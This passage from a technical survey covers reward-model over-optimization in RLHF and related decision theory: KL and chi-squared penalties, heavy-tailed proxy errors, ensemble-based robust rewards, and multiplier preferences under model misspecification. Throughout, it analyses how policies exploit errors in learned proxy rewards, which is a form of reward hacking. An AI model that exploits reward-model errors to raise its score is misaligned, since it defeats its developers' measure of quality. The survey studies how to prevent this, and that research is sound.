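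Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. For this method, the curve was $d(a - bd)$. They chose this form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a similar change in reward, so the same number of nats can represent different amounts of optimization in the two methods.

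They ran most of these experiments with no KL penalty. When they added one, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, training settled at a shorter distance from the initial policy, much as if they had stopped it early. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy reward but produced no measurable gain in the gold reward. The theory predicts the higher proxy reward, since a KL-regularized optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its distance.

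In this experiment, the KL coefficient determined the point reached on the curve but did not raise the curve. A developer who wants to reach the peak needs another measure of quality to find it. Gao and colleagues caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty.

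More data raised the curve. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance, but beyond that they improved steadily. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) therefore examines how the KL budget should depend on the number of comparisons.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold reward mainly to proxies that fail on unusual responses. For instance, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so well past the point where length helps. Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise with half the gold reward's variance, two thirds of any gain in the proxy is real, however large the gain.

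The gold model was a stand-in for people and had the same architecture as the proxies, so real human judgements might diverge from a proxy in other ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also describes DPO and similar methods, which have no explicit reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

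### When errors have heavy tails

The bound of $\sqrt{2v\,\mathrm{KL}}$ assumed Gaussian errors. The general bound contains $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{d/b}]$, which is infinite for every $b$ if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

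Suppose an error above $t$ has probability $1/t^3$ under the reference policy. A new policy raises that probability to $1/\sqrt t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

| Error above | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the new policy | KL divergence | Proxy reward from these errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | $10^{-12}$ | 1% | 0.22 | At least 100 |
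| 1 million | $10^{-18}$ | 0.1% | 0.034 | At least 1,000 |
| 100 million | $10^{-24}$ | 0.01% | 0.0045 | At least 10,000 |

Further down the table, the policy gets closer to the reference and its proxy reward grows. In the last row it behaves exactly like the reference policy 99.99% of the time, so its ordinary responses are no better than the reference's. No KL coefficient prevents this, because the penalty shrinks towards zero while the proxy reward rises.

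If the errors instead have an exponential tail, so that the probability of an error $d$ above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, raising that probability to $p$ adds roughly $pt$ to the proxy reward and about as many nats to the divergence. The ratio stays near one however large $t$ is, so the change lowers the penalized reward when the coefficient $\beta$ is above 1. This is also exactly the range of $\beta$ in which $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{d/\beta}]$ is finite. The best KL-regularized policy exists only under a similar condition, which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states as a finite $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{r/\beta}]$.

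The exponential limit on the opponent excludes every heavy-tailed reduction in reward from the robust set, at any $\beta$. A KL penalty therefore does not protect an agent against a proxy with rare but enormous errors.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ towards zero raises expected true quality without limit. This result depends heavily on independence. In one of their examples, the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality, but its errors are large for middling responses and zero for all others. Selecting for a very high proxy reward then yields middling responses with large errors.

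To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately Gaussian. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was very unlikely to write it. Training Llama to produce it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed something worse.

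These results are hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' curves if errors are independent, since light-tailed independent errors should not cause a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors are dependent, so that the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain RLHF's success. Heavy tails remain a risk for future rewards, such as the profit of a trading system. Capping the reward removes the tail, but a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid the largest losses.

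The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training may never find them. An algorithm that learns from its own samples is unlikely to generate a response with a probability of $10^{-12}$. This protection comes from the limits of the search, so a stronger optimizer would weaken it.

### Chi-squared penalties

A different divergence gives a bound that doesn't need exponential tails. The chi-squared divergence is

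$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)^2\right],$$

which is twice the Gini cost $G$ that produces mean-variance preferences when the opponent pays it. If errors average zero under the reference policy and have variance $v$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[d] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)d\right] \le \sqrt{v\,\chi^2}.$$

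The errors only need a finite variance. The policy in the first row of the heavy-tail table has a KL divergence of 0.22, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, built the chi-squared penalty into DPO by replacing $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} + \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This is equivalent to penalizing both the KL and chi-squared divergences from the reference policy. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, a KL penalty alone allows a response to become up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference policy, while the combined penalty limits the factor to roughly $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

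One of their examples has four responses, two of which are so rare that the data may include neither. In that case the data can't show which of the two is good, and here the reward model scores the wrong one higher. The table gives the best policies at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Reference policy | KL penalty | Combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
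| Overrated | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Underrated | 1 | 0 | 5% | Below 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 40% | Below 0.1% | 1.6% |
| **Expected true reward** | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

A higher KL coefficient would help, but even at its best setting, about 0.55, the KL penalty yields 0.34, compared with 0.37 for the combined penalty at its own best setting. The gap matters more when the two unknown responses are rarer. If each has a reference probability of 0.05%, the best KL policy falls 0.03 short of always giving the safe response, while the best combined policy falls only 0.003 short.

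Huang and colleagues then trained a model with a billion parameters to summarize online posts, and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's summary, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO | With the combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
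| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The methods are nearly tied at the usual setting of $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass. The combined penalty mainly helps when developers set the coefficient too low or train for too long, but its win rate still drops to 48% after four passes at $\beta = 0.05$.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reached a chi-squared penalty from another direction. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one on the reference policy's behaviour. Let $\Delta$ be a policy's gain over the reference policy in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations, and let $\rho$ be the correlation. The gain in true reward is then at least

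$$\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward improves by at least 0.5. If the policy has to move to a divergence of 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is negative and guarantees no improvement.

The divergence in this bound compares how often two policies visit each situation and take each action there. RLHF penalizes only differences in which actions they choose. The two are equivalent when a model writes a single response, but in longer tasks small changes in action can lead to very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties, including on a simulated insulin controller whose proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, each with the best coefficient they tried.

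| Penalty | RLHF | Insulin control (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on situations and actions | Equivalent to KL on actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | Equivalent to chi-squared on actions | −47.6 |
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |

Having some penalty made an enormous difference in both tasks. Replacing KL with chi-squared made very little difference, and in RLHF the effect was smaller than the variation between runs. For insulin control, the important factor was penalizing changes in the situations the policy reached. The experimenters could pick the best coefficients because they knew the true reward, which a developer would not know.

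### Reasoning models without the penalty

In 2025, several developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, dropped the KL term. They usually started from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question. GRPO's objective, as set out in *BFS-PO* (2026), includes a KL penalty towards the frozen initial model. *DAPO* (2025) removed that penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. It also replaced the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise.

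*UloRL* (2025) followed DAPO in removing the KL penalty. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) sets the KL coefficient to zero in both the reward and the training loss for its main experiments, and uses no entropy bonus. But the PPO and GRPO runs in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) keep a KL penalty, even though the reward only checks the answer.

Dropping the penalty makes sense if its main purpose was to contain errors in a learned reward. A rule that checks answers can still be wrong, for example by rejecting a correct answer in an unusual format. But its errors are bounded, so they cannot have heavy tails, and it does not become less accurate merely because the policy has moved away from a set of human comparisons. Because the rule scores only the final answer, at $\beta = 0$ the objective does not reward the model for keeping its explanations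 readable or retaining unrelated skills.

Where developers keep the penalty, its effect depends on how they compute it, so two training reports that give the same $\beta$ may describe different penalties. Developers estimate the divergence from sampled responses, and an estimate can be right on average while its gradient, which training uses, is wrong. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems at $\beta = 0.1$ and compared several ways of adding the estimate to the reward or the loss. The versions whose gradients were correct on average always outperformed a version with biased gradients.

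Another experiment separates the effect of the objective from the effect of the training process. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. If each round of training reaches its optimum, the policy after $i$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{ir/\beta}$, which is also the optimum for the original reference with the coefficient lowered to $\beta/i$. Resetting the reference worked better than lowering the coefficient on that schedule, which worked better than keeping it fixed. Since resetting and lowering the coefficient have the same optimum, the advantage of resetting must come from the path that training takes, not from a robustness property of the optimum.

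### Less optimization of the same proxy

In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse the gap between the score that developers measure in training and the policy's true objective. They divide it into sampling error, error in the proxy reward from the shift in responses since the reward model's training, and error in the penalty from clipping the KL estimate.

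In the part that comes from the shift, both objectives contain the same KL term, so it cancels. What remains is the proxy's average error on the new policy's responses, which is at most

$$\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\sqrt{L},$$

where $L$ is the proxy's mean squared error on its training distribution and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's prompts and responses have moved from that distribution. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the typical training error is 0.1. At a chi-squared divergence of 24, the bound is 0.5, or half the entire range. The KL penalty can reduce the first factor by holding the policy back, though a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a small chi-squared divergence. It has no effect on $L$.

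Developers often clip the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities at a threshold $\tau$, because a few extreme responses can otherwise make training unstable. Tang and colleagues show that a lower threshold reduces sampling error but leaves a mismatch with the intended objective that more data does not remove. With a threshold of 10, a response whose log ratio is 50 receives a penalty of $10\beta$ instead of $50\beta$, so clipping penalizes the policy too little for the responses that have moved furthest from the reference.

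Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use this limitation to argue against relying on the penalty. Staying near the reference policy limits how hard the system optimizes the proxy but doesn't make the proxy more accurate. The penalty can also block real improvements, because it applies to good departures from the reference as well as bad ones.

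Developers can correct the proxy directly by collecting new comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that if developers cover a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model at each stage, the final gold reward rises by $b\,d\log k$. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same and that distances add up across stages. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption.

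Wang and colleagues change the training reward instead, using a set of plausible rewards around the learned one. Their method minimizes regret, or how far a policy falls short of the best policy for whichever reward turns out to be right. It reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A standard method that maximizes the worst-case reward reached only 0.79, so in this test it performed worse than trusting the learned reward.

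## 2018 to 2026: when none of the candidate models is right

Someone with several models of the same situation may doubt which of them is right, and also whether any of them is. The maxmin rule addresses only the first doubt, because its opponent picks the worst model in a set and can never choose one outside it. Multiplier preferences let the opponent choose distributions other than the given model, but they start from a single reference model. Hansen and Sargent acknowledge that their earlier work grouped rival models with all the other distributions near the reference. A well-supported rival theory was therefore treated the same as an arbitrary distortion at the same distance from the reference.

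They now call a model "structured" if there is a substantive reason to consider it, such as a scientific theory or parameters with a clear meaning. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), which applies the idea to games, describes structured models as ones the decision maker is prepared to defend. All other distributions are unstructured and serve only to represent ways the structured models might be wrong.

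### A protective belt around a set of models

In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, first drafted in 2019 and published in 2025, Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen, Maccheroni and Marinacci combine the two doubts in one rule. The decision maker lists a set $Q$ of structured models. The opponent may choose any distribution $p$, but pays for its distance from the nearest structured model:

$$V(f) = \min_p \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + \theta \min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) \Big\}.$$

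(They write the penalty weight as $\lambda$, and also allow costs other than KL divergence.) Since both operations are minimizations, their order doesn't matter. We can fix a structured model $q$, solve the opponent's problem with the exponential formula, and then take the worst result:

$$V(f) = \min_{q \in Q} \Big\{ -\theta \log \mathbb{E}_q\big[e^{-u(f)/\theta}\big] \Big\}.$$

If $Q$ contains one model, this is the multiplier rule. As $\theta$ grows without limit, the expression in braces approaches the expected utility under $q$, and the rule becomes maxmin over $Q$.

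Suppose a farmer can lease out a field for a sure return of 5 or plant a crop that returns 10 in a normal season, 0 in a drought and $-30$ in a flood. The farmer has two weather models.

| | Normal | Drought | Flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry model | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| Wet model | 85% | 10% | 5% |

The next table gives the value of planting. The criterion uses the lower of the two model values.

| $\theta$ | Planting, dry model | Planting, wet model | Choice |
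|---|---|---|---|
| Without limit | 6.7 | 7.0 | Plant |
| 200 | 6.6 | 6.8 | Plant |
| 50 | 6.3 | 6.0 | Plant |
| 25 | 5.8 | 4.5 | Lease |
| 10 | 2.9 | −3.5 | Lease |

When $\theta$ is high, the dry model determines the value because planting has a lower expected return under it. Below a $\theta$ of about 91, the wet model determines the value because it makes floods more likely. The farmer switches to leasing when $\theta$ falls to about 29. A farmer who used multiplier preferences with only the dry model would keep planting until $\theta$ fell to about 16.

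At $\theta = 25$ the farmer leases the field even though both models give planting a higher expected return. A farmer who fears that both models are wrong has a reason to do this. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* proves that, under this criterion, only the maxmin rule over $Q$ always follows the models when they agree on which choice has the higher expected utility. The KL version does follow them for bets with the same two prizes. If every structured model makes one event at least as likely as another, the decision maker is willing to bet on the first rather than the second.

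With a fixed $\theta$, adding a model to $Q$ can never raise the value of an option. The 2022 working paper points out that this may miss part of the effect of adding a model, because someone with a richer set of models may worry less that the truth lies outside it. Raising $\theta$ as the set grows could represent this, but the theory does not determine by how much. If $\theta$ stays fixed, adding a mixture of existing models, such as an equal blend of the dry and wet models, does not change an option's value. The average of $e^{-u/\theta}$ under the blend lies between its averages under the two models, so the blend is never worse than both.

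### Two preferences instead of one

The axioms for this criterion describe two linked preferences. The first, which the four economists call the mental preference, ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good under every structured model, after allowing for errors in that model. This preference can be incomplete. In the example, it ranks planting above leasing when $\theta$ is above 29 and leasing above planting when $\theta$ is below 16. In between, the two models rank the options differently, so it gives no ranking.

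The second is the behavioural preference, which has to be complete because the farmer must do something with the field. Two axioms connect it to the mental preference. Consistency requires the farmer to follow the mental preference wherever it gives a ranking. Caution requires the farmer to take a sure outcome unless the mental preference ranks the uncertain option at least as high. At $\theta = 25$, caution therefore requires the farmer to choose leasing. Together with the other axioms, caution also makes the criterion use the worst structured model instead of, for example, an average.

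The mental preference satisfies weak certainty independence, the axiom that allows caution to depend on the size of the stakes. If it satisfied Gilboa and Schmeidler's stronger axiom, certainty independence, the behavioural preference would be maxmin over $Q$, and the fear of misspecification would have no effect on choices.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, the set of distributions comes from the person's preferences. Here $Q$ is part of the description of the problem, like the list of available options. The axioms cover how to use a set of models cautiously, but not how to choose which models to include.

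### Separate penalties for priors and likelihoods

Caution is a demanding axiom because the worst model determines the farmer's choice even if the farmer considers that model unlikely. Without caution, the farmer can also use a prior $\mu$, which gives each structured model a probability. The prior may be wrong too, which is a different error from a mistake in a model's likelihood (the probabilities it assigns to outcomes).

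Hansen and Sargent argue that the way we represent a lack of confidence should depend on which of these is in doubt. They introduced separate penalties for the two in 2007. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, extended the approach to continuous time. If $V_\theta(q)$ is the multiplier value of an option under model $q$, the rule with two penalties is

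$$\min_\nu \Big\{ \sum_q \nu(q)\,V_\theta(q) + \xi\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\mu) \Big\}.$$

The opponent pays $\theta$ per unit for distorting a model and $\xi$ per unit for replacing the prior $\mu$ with $\nu$.

Suppose the farmer gives each weather model a probability of one half and has $\theta = 25$. If the farmer fully trusts this prior, $\xi$ is infinite and planting is worth the average of its two values, about 5.15, so the farmer plants. If $\xi$ is below about 1.4, the farmer leases. As $\xi$ approaches zero, the value of planting falls to 4.5, the same as under the cautious criterion.

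When $\xi$ equals $\theta$, the rule is the same as the multiplier rule with the average of the two models as its single reference. The econometrician Gary Chamberlain suggested this case in 2020. Someone who averages their models and then applies one KL penalty therefore treats doubt about the prior and doubt about the models as equally serious, perhaps unintentionally.

A prior also loses its usual meaning when no model in $Q$ is right, because it makes little sense to ask for the probability that the dry model is right. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* suggests interpreting $\mu(q)$ as the probability that $q$ is the best approximation to the truth. The axioms for the rule with two penalties are still incomplete.

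#### Structured ambiguity over time

Decisions over time give another reason to separate the two doubts. Epstein and Schneider remedied inconsistent plans by enlarging the set of distributions until it was rectangular.

Hansen and Sargent use this remedy for doubt about structured models where it suits the problem. If a model's parameter can move freely within fixed bounds, any value today can follow any value yesterday, so the set is already rectangular. If the parameter is constant and only the prior is in doubt, enlarging the set to make it rectangular adds distributions in which today's beliefs come from one prior and tomorrow's from another.

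These additions matter because Hansen and Sargent want to apply a test that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. Good thought a minimax decision was reasonable only if its worst-case prior was reasonable. An enlarged set may fail this test because its worst case can be a distribution the decision maker never thought possible.

Hansen and Sargent use a KL penalty instead of a fixed set of models to represent doubt about whether any structured model is right, because enlarging such a set would leave the opponent almost unrestricted. The resulting preferences are a case of Maccheroni and colleagues' dynamic variational preferences, so they are time consistent.

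### Concern that depends on how well the models fit

In all these rules, $\theta$ stays the same however well the models predict. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent whose concern changes with the evidence. The agent acts repeatedly and observes an outcome each time. It values each action by averaging the action's multiplier values over the structured models, as in the rule with two penalties when $\xi$ is infinite.

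After each outcome, the agent updates its prior by Bayes' rule and also resets the penalty weight. After $t$ periods,

$$\theta_t = \frac{c\,t}{L_t}.$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant and $L_t$ is a log-likelihood ratio that compares the record's probability under the best distribution in a much broader class with its probability under the best structured model. In the simplest case, with finitely many outcomes that the agent's actions do not affect, $L_t/t$ is the KL divergence of the observed frequencies from the nearest structured model. A poor fit therefore lowers $\theta$ and makes the agent more cautious.

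Lanzani gives an example in which an agent without this concern loses money forever. A coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent's two models put the chance at 90% and 40%. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong bet costs 1, and not betting pays 0. The 40% model fits better, with a divergence of 0.08 compared with 0.31 for the 90% model. An expected-utility maximizer eventually trusts the 40% model, bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per bet.

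With Lanzani's rule, $\theta$ settles at $c/0.08$. Under the 40% model, betting on tails has a positive multiplier value only if $\theta$ is above about 2.5, so the agent stops betting if $c$ is below 0.2. It never learns the coin's true bias, but it notices that its best model fits badly.

Lanzani's main result describes what an agent does in the long run if its behaviour settles on one action and no structured model correctly predicts that action's outcomes.

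| How concern, $1/\theta$, responds to the average misfit $L_t/t$ | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| It becomes negligible relative to the misfit | Expected utility under the best-fitting models |
| It stays proportional to the misfit | Multiplier preferences around the best-fitting models, with $\theta$ equal to $c$ divided by their divergence from the truth |
| It grows without limit relative to the misfit | Maxmin over all distributions that do not contradict what the models rule out |

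The same agent can thus arrive at any of three standard decision rules, depending on how harshly it judges its models. If a structured model predicts the outcomes correctly, an agent with proportional concern ends up maximizing expected utility.

Lanzani also argues that proportional concern is the most reasonable. With a suitable $c$, the agent earns on average at least roughly what it could guarantee against every possible outcome, and does nearly as well as possible when one of its models is almost right. In some problems, any rule that is always much more lenient or much more demanding fails one of these tests. The guarantee requires that the same model fits best whatever the agent does, so it does not cover problems in which the agent learns only about the option it chooses and different models fit different options best. The right $c$ also varies from problem to problem, so the designer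 still has to choose it.

The agent's behaviour may never settle. In Lanzani's account of monetary policy, a central bank follows a conservative policy whose effects its models explain well, so its concern fades and it tries a more aggressive one. The models explain that policy's effects poorly, so concern rises and the bank returns to the conservative policy.

Lanzani's rule uses data to set $\theta$ according to how well the reference model has fitted the actual record, so it can make an agent more cautious as evidence accumulates. Anderson and colleagues' detection-error method also uses data to set $\theta$, but it does not take that fit into account.

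### When the fear of error changes nothing

Two papers from 2026 apply these preferences to statistical estimation. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* introduces constrained multiplier preferences, in which the opponent incurs a KL penalty and must also leave unchanged the parts of the model that the researcher trusts. A researcher might trust what a model implies about certain averages but not the full distribution of the data.

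The paper derives the best estimators for large samples. If the researcher minimizes squared error and imposes no constraints, the best choice is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value under which the data are most probable. This is still true if the only constraint is on the mean of the trusted sample averages. If the researcher also trusts what the model implies about their higher moments, such as their variance, the best estimator adds a linear correction based on those averages.

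Economists who distrust a model often fit it to only a few features of the data. According to the paper, this wastes information unless the researcher is extremely averse to misspecification. The paper also proposes simple estimators for researchers who cannot say how averse they are. These estimators perform reasonably well across different levels of aversion, but the paper examines them only for a single parameter and a single trusted feature.

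*You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) independently reaches a similar conclusion, using a KL budget around a model combined with every possible prior. In one example, a regulator must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial conducted only in Pennsylvania. More patients from Pennsylvania would not reveal how the drug works elsewhere. Yet in large samples, the regulator's best decision rule is the same as if the trial represented the whole country, whatever the size of the KL budget.

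Adusumilli attributes this to symmetry. The opponent can distort the model equally in either direction, and the losses from errors are also symmetric, so departing from the usual estimator only gives the opponent something to exploit. The penalty weight matters in the farmer's problem because that problem lacks this symmetry, since a rare flood would ruin the crop but not affect the lease.

### Outcomes that every model rules out

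As with a single reference, the KL penalty keeps the opponent from putting probability on any outcome that has zero probability under every structured model. A crop disease that has zero probability under both weather models therefore doesn't affect the farmer's choice, even if it would give planting a return of $-100$.

The farmer's choice can change even if only one model allows for the disease. If the wet model gives the disease a probability of 0.1%, taken from the chance of a normal season, the value of planting at $\theta = 30$ falls from 5.1 to 4.1, and the farmer switches to leasing.

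In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, this restriction comes from an axiom called objective coherence. The axiom requires the mental preference to rank two options equally if they yield the same result with probability one under every structured model. Two crops that differ only in their resistance to the disease must therefore rank equally. Lanzani avoids the problem by assuming that the structured models give positive probability to everything that can happen.

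Removing the axiom allows other penalty functions, which can assign a finite penalty to outcomes that all the models exclude. The farmer would then have some protection against the disease, but would still need to include it among the possible states.

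## 2020 to 2026: a penalty over candidate reward functions

The multiplier rule applies to candidate rewards without any new mathematics. If the candidates $r_1,\dots,r_n$ have reference probabilities $q_i$, a policy $\pi$ that returns $V(\pi,r_i)$ under each candidate is worth

$$-\theta\log\sum_i q_i\,e^{-V(\pi,r_i)/\theta}.$$

AI researchers have mostly worked with close variants of this rule. The variants differ in whether the opponent changes the probabilities once for the whole policy or separately for each response.

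### One opponent for the whole policy

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) studies a designer who writes a reward with only one environment in mind. In its test world, the designer plans for dirt, grass and a target, but the robot later meets lava. Since the designer never considered lava, rewards that penalize it and rewards that favour it fit the designer's choice equally well. The robot samples these rewards and plans for the worst one, so it avoids the lava. The same rule would also make it avoid good things the designer didn't foresee, such as a pot of gold.

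Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, infer a distribution over candidate reward functions from demonstrations. They consider the pure worst case too cautious, so they maximize a weighted sum of a policy's expected return and its average return over the worst candidates. In the two-plan example, where $r_2$ has a reference probability of 10%, the worst tenth of the distribution is $r_2$. If the expected return has weight $\lambda$, plan A scores $7\lambda - 20(1-\lambda)$ and plan B scores $4.9\lambda + 4(1-\lambda)$, so A scores higher only if $\lambda$ is above 0.92. Ellsberg's 1961 proposal had much the same form.

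Brown and colleagues note that their method also works with other convex risk measures, including entropic risk, the finance term for the exponential formula. With entropic risk, the method is the multiplier rule over candidate rewards. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the original weighted sum to continuous problems with unknown dynamics.

Differentiating the exponential formula gives a way to train a policy on the multiplier version. The developer estimates the policy's return under every candidate, computes the tilted probabilities $p^*_i$, takes an ordinary reinforcement learning step on the blended reward $\sum_i p^*_i r_i$, and repeats. The blend changes during training because the opponent shifts weight towards candidates under which the current policy gives a low return.

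### A separate opponent for each response

Developers of language models usually represent doubt about the reward with an ensemble, which is several reward models trained for the same task. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* lets the opponent change the distribution of scores separately for each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The result is an effective reward,

$$\tilde r(x,y) = -\theta\log\sum_i q_i\,e^{-r_i(x,y)/\theta},$$

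which replaces the proxy reward in the usual KL-regularized objective. The training algorithm stays the same.

The paper shows that three earlier ways of combining an ensemble are limits or approximations of this formula. The formula approaches the mean score as $\theta$ goes to infinity and the lowest score as $\theta$ goes to zero. Its variance approximation gives the third rule, the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, with $\lambda = 1/(2\theta)$.

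We can test the approximation on two responses scored by five equally trusted reward models. Four models give the first response a 2 and one gives it $-3$. Four give the second response a 0 and one gives it 5. Both sets of scores have a mean of 1 and a variance of 4.

| $\theta$ | Effective reward, one low score | Effective reward, one high score | Variance formula, either response |
|---|---|---|---|
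| Without limit | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 1 | −1.4 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.4 | −2.4 | 0.1 | −4.0 |
| Approaching 0 | −3.0 | 0.0 | Falls without limit |

The exact formula penalizes the response with one very low score much more than the response with one very high score. The variance formula penalizes both equally, and at $\theta = 1$ it gives the second response a lower score than any model in the ensemble does. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* acknowledges this problem for small values of $\theta$. It still recommends the variance formula for small ensembles, because five models are too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%.

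#### How the two levels differ

An opponent who can choose new probabilities for each response is at least as strong as one who must choose a single set for the whole policy, because the first can always choose the same probabilities for every response. The effective reward therefore never gives a policy a higher value than the whole-policy rule does with the same $\theta$.

Suppose two candidate rewards are equally likely. Response $a$ is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, response $b$ is worth 0 and 10, and response $c$ is worth 3 under both. At $\theta = 2$, $a$ and $b$ each have an effective reward of 1.4, so training on the effective reward favors $c$. Under the whole-policy rule, choosing $a$ and $b$ equally often is worth 5, because it averages 5 under either candidate. The effective reward doesn't capture this benefit of mixing because it scores each response separately.

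In its Lavaland experiments, *Inverse Reward Design* used the hard worst case and found that taking the lowest reward at each step was substantially more robust than taking the lowest total for a whole path. The paper suggests that this was because the robot had only a small sample of rewards. To protect a whole path, a single sampled reward must assign low values to every dangerous kind of terrain, whereas the step-by-step method can combine one reward's low value for lava with another's low value for something else. The step-by-step opponent, which is the stronger of the two, can partly make up for a small sample, although it also guards against combinations of values that no single candidate contains.

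### The optimistic twin

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* also derives a second effective reward by a Bayesian route. It treats "this response is optimal" as an event whose probability is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, averages that probability over the uncertain reward, and applies Bayes' rule with the reference policy as the prior. The resulting policy maximizes the usual KL-regularized objective with the reward

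$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}(x,y) = \beta\log\sum_i q_i\,e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Uncertainty now raises the reward. At $\beta = 1$, the response with one very low score gets a reward of 1.8, and the response with one very high score gets 3.4. If the high score is an error in one reward model, optimizing this formula trains the policy to exploit that error.

The paper calls this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model under its assumed likelihood, when robustness is not a concern. But a Bayesian who averages the KL-regularized objective over the candidates would use the mean score. The extra optimism comes from assuming that the response was optimal, which gives more credence to the candidates that rate it highly and so changes beliefs about the reward as well as the response. Mathematically, this is the risk-seeking controller in Jacobson's cooperative game.

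### One coefficient or two

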